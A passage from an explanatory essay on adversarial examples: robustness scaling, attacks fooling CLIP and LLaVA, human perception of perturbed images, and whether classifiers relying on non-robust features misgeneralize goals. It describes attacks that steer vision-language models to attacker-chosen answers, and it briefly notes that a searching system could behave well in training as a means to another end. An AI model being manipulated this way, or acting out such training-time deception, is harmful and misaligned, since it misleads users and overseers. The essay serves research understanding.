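The long-range predictions are less encouraging. Robust accuracy is expected to level off near 90%, roughly what the paper's few human testers achieved. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips, which is up to a billion times the computation used for the paper's best model. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from extending a fitted curve very far, and the experiments covered only one family of networks on one collection of tiny pictures. But the slower progress on the leaderboard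 is consistent with the broader conclusion that current methods gain robustness slowly as they scale.

Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself, because the attack makes some images unrecognisable. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed those images, their best classifier's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. Attacks still succeeded on about one in five of the remaining images.

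Scaling up ordinary training also seems to help only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models under changes such as random noise, geometric masks and added objects. On average, ten times as much training data reduced the success rate of these changes by about 3.2%, and a tenfold larger model reduced it by 13.4%. None of these changes used the models' own gradients, and some are plainly visible, so the study provides little evidence about the attacks that exploit non-robust features most directly.

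### Are large pretrained models still fooled?

Training on huge, varied collections of images has not removed the weakness. CLIP, a widely used model, learned to match pictures from the web with their captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the description that fits best. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), it classified 59.69% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly but only 1.15% under attack. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) conclude that neural networks in general are still far less robust than human vision.

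Developers can adversarially train CLIP after its original training, but the results so far are modest. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average accuracy across many datasets of 55.84% on ordinary images and 38.39% under an attack that could change each colour value by only 1/255.

Adversarial training works better when it starts earlier. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a version of CLIP trained on attacked images from the beginning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to process them. On attacked images, the original LLaVA averaged 1.0 across two captioning tests and two question-answering tests. A version whose image component had received some adversarial training after its original training averaged 20.1, and a version with adversarial training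 throughout averaged 61.5.

The attacks on the most robust version also looked different. When the attacker tried to make it describe a football as a cube, the altered picture showed a more cube-like object. The original LLaVA gave the same wrong answer after a change that looked like noise and left the ball round. One would expect this difference from the third theorem, although the theorem covers only the two-cloud model.

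Giving a model more time to reason does not replace this training. McDonald and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's reasoning model o1-v on pictures designed to fool a different system, Google's Bard. The pictures fooled o1-v 46% of the time, and 39% with the most reasoning tested. In their own experiments, extra reasoning helped mainly when the model was already fairly robust. One attacked picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. A model with a robust image component mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The ordinary version wrote that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer, because longer reasoning could not make up for what its image component had missed.

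These tests mostly use open models, because the strongest attacks need access to a model's parameters. None covers the leading commercial systems of late 2026, so the tests cannot show how robust those systems are.

### Is the loss of ordinary accuracy necessary?

In the two-cloud example, robust training must lose some accuracy, because any other rule is less accurate than the standard one. But in the setting from Ilyas and colleagues where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, robust training finds it by ignoring the fragile input, and loses no accuracy. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which case photographs resemble.

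The leaderboard suggests that much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training in 2018 was avoidable. That year's adversarially trained network was 7.6 points less accurate on ordinary images than the standard network in the table. The 2024 leader is only 1.1 points less accurate than the standard network, and it is far more robust than the 2018 one. Accuracy and robustness could not both have improved if every gain in robustness required a fixed loss of accuracy.

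The remaining loss of ordinary accuracy is larger than 1.1 points suggests, however, because the leader is a much larger network than the standard model in the table and trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best standard classifiers get nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 right, so the loss would be around six points. The combined system in the table has higher ordinary accuracy because it mixes the answers of a standard network with those of a robust one, but its robust accuracy is four points lower than the leader's.

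The training procedure also matters. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with standard training and then switched to adversarial training. Compared with adversarial training alone, and with the same total number of passes through the data, this produced classifiers that were more accurate on ordinary images and about as robust, and it used 8% to 25% less computation. The final objective was the same, so some of the usual loss of accuracy must come from how the optimisation proceeds. Newer methods still often lose some accuracy, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls "a common trade-off in adversarial training".

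Adversarial training can greatly reduce CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* reports that one such method, TeCoA, raised CLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.15% to 18.89% but cut its ordinary accuracy from 59.69% to 34.89%. Another, FARE, kept ordinary accuracy at 48.79% but reached only 14.00% under attack. The paper's own method, which adjusts the prompts given to the model, scored 65.96% on ordinary images and 58.42% under attack. If that result holds up, the trade-off for CLIP is mostly a product of earlier methods. But the scores are so far above the others that the method needs testing with attacks designed specifically against it, since such attacks have lowered several scores on RobustBench.

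Training for robustness can also lower accuracy in ways that standard test images don't show. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested CLIP models on natural variation in images, with no computed attack, and found that robust versions did worse than the ordinary one in most cases. This fits the earlier results with artificial fog, where adversarial training also lowered accuracy.

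## How different are human and machine categories when both are measured?

Some of the small changes that fool classifiers also influence people, but far less. A change that reverses most networks' answers typically shifts human choices by less than ten percentage points, unless the attack targeted an adversarially trained network. Networks also give confident labels to many images in which people see only noise. The size of this second difference is hard to judge, because nobody has measured the full range of images that people would accept as, say, a cat.

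### Attacked images shown for a moment

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for attacks that would transfer from networks to people. They altered each photograph to fool ten networks at once, and gave every network an extra first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, roughly as the eye does. In the main comparison, they changed each colour value by at most 32 of its 255 steps. Changes of this size are visible, but people with plenty of time generally still give the original label.

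The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". For comparison, the researchers turned the change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its size and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. The unflipped change fooled two networks outside the original ten 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped one altered their answers in fewer than 1.5% of cases.

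People made more mistakes with the unflipped change. Their error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, or about two thirds of a standard deviation, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping team.

An increase in errors could simply mean that the change hid something important, such as a cat's ears. Another condition therefore offered only wrong answers. For example, participants might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The changes in this condition were slightly larger, at up to 40 steps. Participants picked the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the change did more than obscure the picture. But hidden detail may still explain some of the extra errors. When 50 other people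 did the cat-and-dog task with no time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of pictures with the unflipped change and 8.9% with the flipped one.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a machine had labelled a picture. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 participants. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns, rather than altered photographs, that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a round golden blob that it labelled a bagel. In the first experiment, participants chose between the network's label and a label taken at random from another picture, and they chose the network's label 74% of the time.

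Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants choosing from 48 labels agreed with the machine more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out that this figure includes people who matched the network on only two of the 48 pictures. Even blindfolded participants would score about 45% by this method. On average, people matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on half the pictures.

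Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the agreement depended on the choice of alternative labels. The network had labelled one picture, which contained a bright orange curve, as a volcano. Few objects have such a curve, so random alternatives are easy to rule out. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well as "volcano" does. Agreement nearly disappeared with alternatives like these.

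| Experiment | Choices | Guessing | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone, random alternative | 2 labels | 50% | 74% |
| Zhou and Firestone, all labels shown | 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, random alternatives | 4 labels | 25% | 49.8% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, similar-looking alternatives | 4 labels | 25% | 28.5% |
| Dujmović and colleagues, new noise-like pictures | 3 pictures | 33% | no better than guessing |

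In the four-label experiments, the network was more than 99% confident in its labels for the pictures, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes to choose from. So people seem to notice a colour or curve that narrows the possibilities, while the network assigns the same picture to one class with near certainty. People agreed with the network no more often on pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random agreed on such a picture more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives looked similar.

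Zhou and Firestone answered part of this by noting that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A classifier's output cannot show this difference because it must always be one of its labels. They also doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda, but suggested that this may be due to the limits of human eyesight and computer screens rather than a different concept of a gibbon. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail after changes that people see easily, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.

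### Small changes and unlimited time

Most of those pictures are unlike the photographs used in attacks that exploit non-robust features, where each colour value changes by a few steps. Veerabadran and colleagues tested changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps in three online experiments with 389 to 396 people each. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

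In the most informative of these experiments, the photograph belonged to neither of the two classes being tested. For example, researchers might alter one copy of a photograph of an omelette toward "cat" and another toward "truck". They sometimes ask people which copy looks more like a cat and sometimes which looks more like a truck. Someone who always picks the sharper or less distorted copy will pick the same one for both questions, and so will be right half the time. A score above 50% therefore shows that people respond to something specific to the class.

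With changes of only two steps, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the changes. People's preference for the predicted copy grew with the size of the change and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance over all four sizes. Inattentive participants may have lowered the scores a little. When asked what a single altered picture showed, people made few mistakes even at 16 steps.

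These results are good evidence of a shared signal, but not that people perceive the features the network relies on. Goh's measurements of leakage in the 2019 datasets showed that an attack can also shift robust features slightly toward the target class. A slight preference for the "cat" copy could come from such a shift, for example if the attack faintly strengthened an edge that resembles an ear. Veerabadran and colleagues' last experiment gives some support to this explanation. Participants preferred attacks made with self-attention networks, which combine information from across the whole image, to attacks made with convolutional networks, which build up from small patches. The self-attention attacks followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people were somewhat more likely to choose the copy whose change contained stronger edges.

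The data from Veerabadran and colleagues also fit their broader explanation, that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Separating the two explanations would require attacks that leave robust features unchanged or push them the wrong way, as the shifted-label dataset did for networks.

### Attacks on robust networks do mislead people

The effect on people is much stronger when the attacked network is robust. Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which attacks fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, 25% lower than on the same images before the attack.

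The team counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class clearly. In 39% of those, about 280 images or nearly 3% of the whole test set, the network's label differed from the original but matched the one most of the people chose. The attack had turned a horse, for example, into a passable picture of something else.

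The study had only three testers, all from the research team and aware of what it was about, but other work supports the finding. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used adversarially trained networks to find small changes that strongly disrupted people's judgments or moved them to a chosen category. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, extra viewing time doesn't always help people recover the right answer after such changes. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports a similar contrast for network-based models of brain scans. Targeted changes revealed brain-like response patterns in models built on robust networks, but not in those built on standard ones.

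Adversarial training therefore makes a network's sensitivities more like ours. A robust network's categories may still differ from ours, because the network can also be insensitive to differences that matter to people.

### Images that only the network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image. To make one, the researchers start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the activity at a chosen layer matches the activity for a natural image, such as a photograph of a dog. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same label. Ilyas and colleagues had used much the same method to build their robustified images.

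About 20 people in each experiment sorted these metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers that matched an early layer. For ten standard vision networks, people did worse with each later layer and were close to guessing on the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. Adversarial examples show that a network can change its answer when people would not, while these metamers show that it can also keep its answer when everything people would recognise has gone.

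Labelled training data do not explain why people fail to recognise the metamers, since networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training networks on pictures with misleading textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Adversarial training made them much easier to recognise, while training with random noise of the same size did not. But people still failed to recognise many late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks.

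More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two equally robust networks differed widely in how recognisable their metamers were. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which also tested people, reaches the conclusion in its title.

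Feather and colleagues also found that when people could not recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, although many networks share the features that let attacks transfer. This complicates the idea of a single "machine" way of seeing.

### Measuring everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure a network's categories as a whole instead of one image at a time. An image with $D$ colour values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in a $D$-dimensional cube. For a class $c$, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all points that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

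$$\{x \in [0,1]^D \mid p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

To sample from this set, they fill an image with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the probability of the class. They stop as soon as the probability exceeds 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collect up to a million samples per class and estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variance of the samples along each of their main directions, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$:

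$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction has nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension $d$, the second neighbour is more than $\mu$ times as far away as the first with probability $\mu^{-d}$. For example, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away in about 39% of cases if $d$ is 10, but in fewer than one case in 10,000 if $d$ is 100. The estimate is the value of $d$ that best fits the observed distances. With limited samples, it is too low for high-dimensional sets, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

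For comparison, Salvatore and colleagues applied the same formulas to natural photographs of each class.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, network | Neighbour estimate, photographs | Neighbour estimate, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 | about 24 | at least 150 |
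| Standard, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not given | not given |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

For CLIP, the researchers used a minimum similarity of 0.6 between image and description in place of a probability. A real photograph of a cat typically scores only about 0.3 against "an image of a cat". When they used a meaningless string of letters as the description, the set of matching images had statistically the same dimension as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both sets looked like noise to a person.

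Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They also offer it as an explanation of adversarial examples. If the "cat" set fills nearly all of image space, then every picture of a dog must be close to it. A simplified model makes this exact. Treat the set as an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ with average radius $R$, placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the set is then approximately

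$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

In the paper's simulation, where each image has 3,072 values, this distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

If this explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found a clear negative relationship between dimension and robust accuracy, though they do not state a correlation coefficient. A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced samples that were only noise, while one with 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Those were the three classes for which its participation ratio was lowest, between 80 and 140.

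### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison uses a collection of photographs to represent the human category, but people would accept many other images too. People ignore faint noise, so anyone who accepts a photograph of a cat will also accept every image very close to it, in any of the 3,072 directions. The full set of images people would accept therefore has full dimension in the strict mathematical sense. So does every network's set, including those of the robust networks, because very small changes to the pixels change a network's confidence only slightly. Salvatore and colleagues do not address this objection.

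Adding the missing noisy photographs would probably not close the gap in the participation ratio, because directions with little variance barely affect it. Suppose a set of images varies along ten directions with a variance of 20 each, so its participation ratio is 10. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every colour value raises the ratio only to about 10.3, although the set now extends in all 3,072 directions. Much stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 51/255, raises it to about 26. But people also accept drawings, cartoons and photographs in false colours, and nobody knows how these would change the ratio.

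So the measured gap may well be real, but it is not a gap in dimension in the sense that the volume argument needs. The simplified model supports this too, because when $d$ equals $D$, the first term vanishes and the distance depends only on the set's width. A ball of full dimension with a radius of 1 would still be at an expected squared distance of about 470 from a random point, almost as far as a set of low dimension. Human categories could thus have full dimension and still be robust, provided they are narrow. With 3,072 dimensions, halving a set's width in every direction divides its volume by about $10^{925}$. There may therefore be vastly more images that only the network accepts, as Salvatore and colleagues conclude, but showing this would require measuring width.

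The sampling method raises a separate problem. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. A standard network needs only a tiny adjustment to classify noise as a cat with high confidence, so the finished samples are still mostly the original noise, and a ratio of 3,060 is expected. If the researchers had started with photographs of dogs, equally tiny adjustments should have produced samples that still looked like dogs, with a ratio near 10. They did repeat the procedure with photographs, but used those runs only to measure distances. The high figure mainly shows that images the network confidently classifies as cats lie close to almost any noise image. This is a striking difference from people, but it does not measure the category's size.

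The comparison among the 18 networks avoids the problem of the human side, since every network went through the same procedure. But the threshold of 0.9 is much stricter for robust networks, which could explain part of the trend. Robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident even about test images they label correctly, so the threshold excludes most of the photographs they recognise. It excludes few for standard networks, which are often at least 95% confident. The sampling could also explain part of the trend, because a robust network requires larger adjustments, which erase more of the original noise.

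Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks. But a network that has stopped using non-robust features should also need larger adjustments before it becomes confident, so we would expect a similar trend from non-robust features too.

A fairer test would use the same search method for the images people accept as for the images networks accept, with people's answers guiding each step. *MAME* describes a similar method, which uses people's responses to explore which physically different images they treat as equivalent.

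## Is a classifier that relies on them pursuing the wrong goal?

A classifier that relies on non-robust features may be pursuing the wrong goal in a limited sense. When an attack works through these features, the classifier still detects the features it learned and gives the label they indicate, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. But the published definitions of goal misgeneralization apply to a classifier only after one decides what counts as a goal and what as a skill, and the answer depends largely on those choices.

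### Agent or device?

Langosco and colleagues wrote their definition for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to take actions that earn reward. It compares two explanations of how the system behaves after conditions change. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other treats it as a device $d$ that follows a fixed rule with no goal. If $\tau$ is the record of what the system observed and did, the two explanations give it the probabilities

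$$P(\tau\mid\text{agent})=\sum_R w_R\,P(\tau\mid R), \qquad P(\tau\mid\text{device})=\sum_d w_d\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

The weights $w_R$ and $w_d$ are the prior plausibilities of each reward and each device. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the system earns little of the intended reward and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

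This was checked in a small grid of squares. One policy kept going to the place where the goal had been during training, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. The probability was about 7% for another policy, which had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

When an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that a classifier labels it "cat", the intended reward is low because the label is wrong. The alteration also counts as the required change in conditions, since Langosco and colleagues list adversarial changes among the ways test data can differ from training data. The difficulty starts when we compare the two explanations.

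Suppose the classifier labels 20 attacked images, with ten classes to choose from, and always picks the class that the non-robust features indicate. Suppose also that we give the goal of picking that class a prior weight of 1/100, and that a system with this goal acts on it 99% of the time. Under the agent explanation, the 20 labels then have a probability of at least $0.01\times0.99^{20}\approx0.008$. If we consider only devices that label at random, the labels have a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the device explanation, so the agent explanation is overwhelmingly favoured. But a device could also follow the rule of picking the class that the non-robust features indicate. If we add that device to the list with the same weight of 1/100, the labels are about equally probable under the two explanations.

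In the grid, describing the policy by its goal is useful because naming one destination replaces a long list of moves from many different squares. A classifier makes only one decision per image, so stating its goal is the same as stating its rule. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to define even for agents. For a classifier, whether it counts as pursuing a goal depends almost entirely on those weights.

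### The operational definition, condition by condition

Shah and colleagues give a definition that applies to any learning system. It requires no reinforcement learning, no internal search and no internal representation of a goal. Its two main terms are:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch.
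- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

The middle condition is easy to check. A standard classifier mislabels almost every attacked image, so its behaviour is not consistent with labelling them correctly.

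It is much less clear whether the classifier is *capable* of labelling them correctly. Shah and colleagues call quick tuning "a thorny question" and illustrate it with a toy assistant that books flights. The assistant scores each flight using three weights, for cost, stops and night travel, and has wrongly learned to favour expensive night flights. Changing the three weights would fix this, so the assistant is capable of booking the right flight. It is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that counts them.

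The earlier example with features A and B resembles the flight assistant. Setting the weight on B to zero leaves a rule that is right 90% of the time under attack, so the classifier already had the capability.

Real networks may be different. In McDonald and colleagues' tests, LLaVA did far better on attacked images when its image component was trained adversarially throughout than when adversarial training came only after ordinary training. This suggests that a standard network lacks much of the skill and has to learn it. The answer also depends on the test setting. A network could probably learn to handle a fixed set of attacked photographs quite quickly, since a dog is still plainly visible in each altered dog picture. But an attacker can compute new changes against the tuned network, whereas nobody in CoinRun moves the coin in response to what the agent has learned.

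Shah and colleagues' last condition requires a "non-trivial task" on which the model scores nearly as well as possible. Without the word "non-trivial", every system would meet this condition, because every system is perfect at the task of outputting whatever it outputs. In the worked example, reporting the sign of B is a suitable task, and the classifier still does it almost every time under attack. The example therefore meets all the conditions and is a case of goal misgeneralization.

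A photograph classifier's task has to be defined without reference to that classifier's own answers. One possible task is to name the class that separately trained networks also assign to the altered picture. In Nakkiran's figures, a new network assigned the attacker's chosen class in 52% to 83% of ordinary attacks, depending on the limit on the size of the alteration. These rates are far above chance but not close to perfect, so the condition that other networks agree is only partly met.

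A newer definition shows why trivial goals need to be excluded. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) require that a system be optimal for the training objective in training and then, under new conditions, be optimal for some other objective while doing very badly on the original one. They say their results also cover systems that are not agents. But their definition does not limit the other objective. If we ignore that no real classifier is exactly optimal, any fixed rule that fails under new conditions would qualify, since we can always invent an objective that rewards its answers.

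Their framework also assumes that a capable system knows how conditions have changed. Their weather-reporting system, for example, learns that its wind gauge has jammed and stops relying on it, but nobody tells a classifier that it is under attack. In the worked example, every fixed rule that is highly accurate on unaltered cases fails under attack. So even a classifier with exactly the intended goal would fail there, and we could learn nothing about its goal from its errors. Photographs are probably a better test, because people label most attacked photographs correctly without any warning.

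### The case for a wrong goal

The best argument for the wrong-goal reading is that a classifier under attack still correctly detects the patterns it learned to detect. These patterns are faint, but they predict the label in ordinary photographs. When an attacker replaces a dog's patterns with a cat's, the classifier detects the cat's patterns and answers "cat" with high confidence. We know that these are real cat patterns because classifiers trained on such pictures, with the altered dogs labelled "cat", could recognise ordinary cats.

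One of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments is a close parallel. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 cases where the choice was clear. Colour and shape had always gone together during training, and when they were separated, the agent usually followed colour. It could still find its way through a maze, so if the designers had wanted it to reach lines, it had learned the wrong goal. An adversarial attack on a photograph similarly separates an animal's visible shape from its non-robust features, and a standard classifier mostly follows the non-robust features.

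An adversarial bug is different. Nakkiran's attack makes one network answer "cat" while ten others remain confident that the picture shows a dog.

| Picture | Visible animal | Non-robust features | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Attack through features | Dog | Cat | Cat |
| Attack through a bug | Dog | Dog | Cat |

In the last row, the classifier's answer matches neither the visible animal nor the features it normally relies on. That looks like capability misgeneralization, while the middle row looks like goal misgeneralization. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues sort adversarial examples this way. This mapping is an inference from their definitions and the attack experiments.

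### Does the mapping hold up?

Different remedies affect features and bugs differently to some extent, as they should if the two are different kinds of failure. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, sharpness-aware minimization more than halved the share of likely bugs among weak attacks but left the features as easy to alter as before. When the attacker could move each value by 8/255, more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network were likely bugs, compared with almost none of those on the standard network. Once the features are harder to alter, an attack of the same size apparently has to rely more on the network's quirks. This shows that the two weaknesses are partly separable, but not that one of them concerns goals.

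The two kinds of failure may also overlap in a single wrong answer. Crawford and colleagues warn that even attacks designed to find bugs may alter some predictive features.

A more serious difficulty is that an attacked image could count as a corrupted observation, since the attack changes the pixels that reach the classifier but not the dog. In slides for their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with this kind of case, an agent that sees the game with altered contrast. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent gets stuck near the top of the map after its view is flipped upside down. By that standard, every adversarial example would be a capability failure.

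The reply is that what matters is how the system behaves, whatever caused the change. The agent with the flipped view did nothing coherent, whereas a classifier attacked through its features gives a specific answer that other networks often share. But that answer may look coherent only because the attacker chose it, and bugs also produce the chosen label almost every time. So neither a high success rate nor a confident answer shows that a skill has survived. The evidence has to come from outside the attacked network, preferably from training a new classifier on the altered pictures rather than from agreement between existing networks, which could merely share a flaw.

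### Skill without a separate goal

Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities in reinforcement learning roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward. In CoinRun, an observer can watch the agent jump over obstacles and separately see where it ends up. With a classifier, the observer sees only the label. If the label is wrong, we can say equally well that the classifier detected cat patterns skilfully and reported the wrong thing, or that it tried to recognise the animal and failed.

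Mikulik (2019) treats capabilities and alignment as separate dimensions of robustness in a short note, *2-D Robustness*, but admits that neither has an obvious measure. In the comments, one reader offered a misclassified image as an example of a pure capability failure, arguing that a classifier has no inner objective. Another asked why it was not a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately. A commenter then suggested experiments to tell the two apart, for example with fine-tuning, and added that capability failures might disappear as models grow while alignment failures get worse. Fine-tuning is essentially Shah and colleagues' test, and it has the problems described above. Testing the prediction about scale could be informative, but a study would have to count bugs and altered features separately as networks grow.

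One could also divide the network itself into skills and a goal. In the weighted vote among features, the feature detectors could count as the skills and the weights as the goal. This works well for the example with A and B, where one weight is clearly responsible for the failure. In a deep network, however, the choice of layer at which to divide skills from goal is arbitrary. A detector near the end may itself combine ears with faint texture, so some of the weighting that was supposed to be the goal already happens inside a skill.

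A related objection is that a classifier does not search for ways to bring anything about. A commenter on Harth's introductory post *Inner Alignment Explain Like I'm 12 Edition* could see no fundamental difference between an imagined cat detector that had learned to look for white animals and an imagined maze solver that had learned to head for red doors, which had always been on the shortest path in training. Harth answered that the maze solver runs a search while the classifier only applies rules. In another reply, Harth said that inner alignment, the problem of a model learning a different objective from the one it was trained on, is defined only for models that search.

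When the reader asked how running a search differs from applying rules, Harth said he didn't know and suggested that there may be a spectrum. Shah et al. and Langosco et al. both say that goal misgeneralization can occur without search. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the wrong-goal reading under their definitions, but it limits what would follow from that reading. Harth's main concern was that a system that searches can behave well during training as a means to some other end, which a classifier that maps pixels to labels can't do.

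### What does talk of goals predict?

The term "generalisation error" means only that accuracy falls under new conditions. Describing a classifier as pursuing the wrong goal also lets us predict which wrong answer it will give. If we know that a picture of a dog carries a cat's non-robust features, we should expect the answer "cat". We can also predict what happens when the intended cue disappears. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in CoinRun, their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so reaching the coin had not been its goal. The model metamers of Feather and colleagues are roughly similar, since networks give them the same labels as the original images even though people can no longer recognise anything in them.

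The goal description implies that more of the same training data should not help much, but that situations where the two goals require different behaviour should. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) builds a training method on such situations, assuming that the reward reliably favours the true goal in them. The paper compares this assumption with those made in research on spurious correlations in supervised learning. Adversarial training follows the same logic, because it alters the non-robust features so that they no longer match the visible animal, and rewards the classifier for labelling the animal. It helps far more than ordinary data does, but it is a much less complete fix than moving the coin was in CoinRun. One likely reason is that the agent had a single simple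 substitute for the coin, while a photograph contains many fragile patterns, and an attacker can exploit whichever ones the classifier still uses.

These predictions all follow from the classifier's reliance on non-robust features, so they don't really require attributing a goal to it. Shah and colleagues do describe several image classifiers as having misgeneralized goals, such as one that detected snow instead of wolves. But a person can name snow and add it to a picture of a husky to see whether the classifier's answer changes. "The class that the non-robust features indicate" is a much vaguer goal, because it covers a large set of patterns that researchers can identify only with the help of trained networks.

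CoinRun also differs from the worked example in the cause of the failure. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right earn the same reward in training, so the reward cannot favour either. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, and their impossibility result depends on it. In the worked example, by contrast, the fragile feature predicts the label better than the robust one, so the training objective favours it.

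## Is it instead predicting labels exactly as it was trained to?

On images from the training distribution, a classifier that relies on non-robust features is doing what it was trained to do. Attacked images usually fall outside that distribution, and the labelled data do not determine the right answer for them. Whether the classifier is wrong to label an altered photograph of a dog "cat" therefore depends on what we take its target to be. "The right target" could mean at least four things, and the claim that the classifier is predicting labels faithfully is convincing for only two of them.

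### Four possible targets

The narrowest target is a low average loss on the training distribution. Standard training measures only this loss, so any feature that lowers it is a good one to use. In the worked example with features A and B, suppose the true label is $+1$, A is $+1$, and an attacker moves B from 0.3 to $-0.3$ without changing A. Inputs with these values also occur without an attack, when the label is $-1$ and A is wrong. The odds that an unaltered input with these values has the label $-1$ are $e^{18-2.2}$, or about seven million to one. So $-1$ is the best answer on the training distribution, and it is wrong here only because an attacker changed B.

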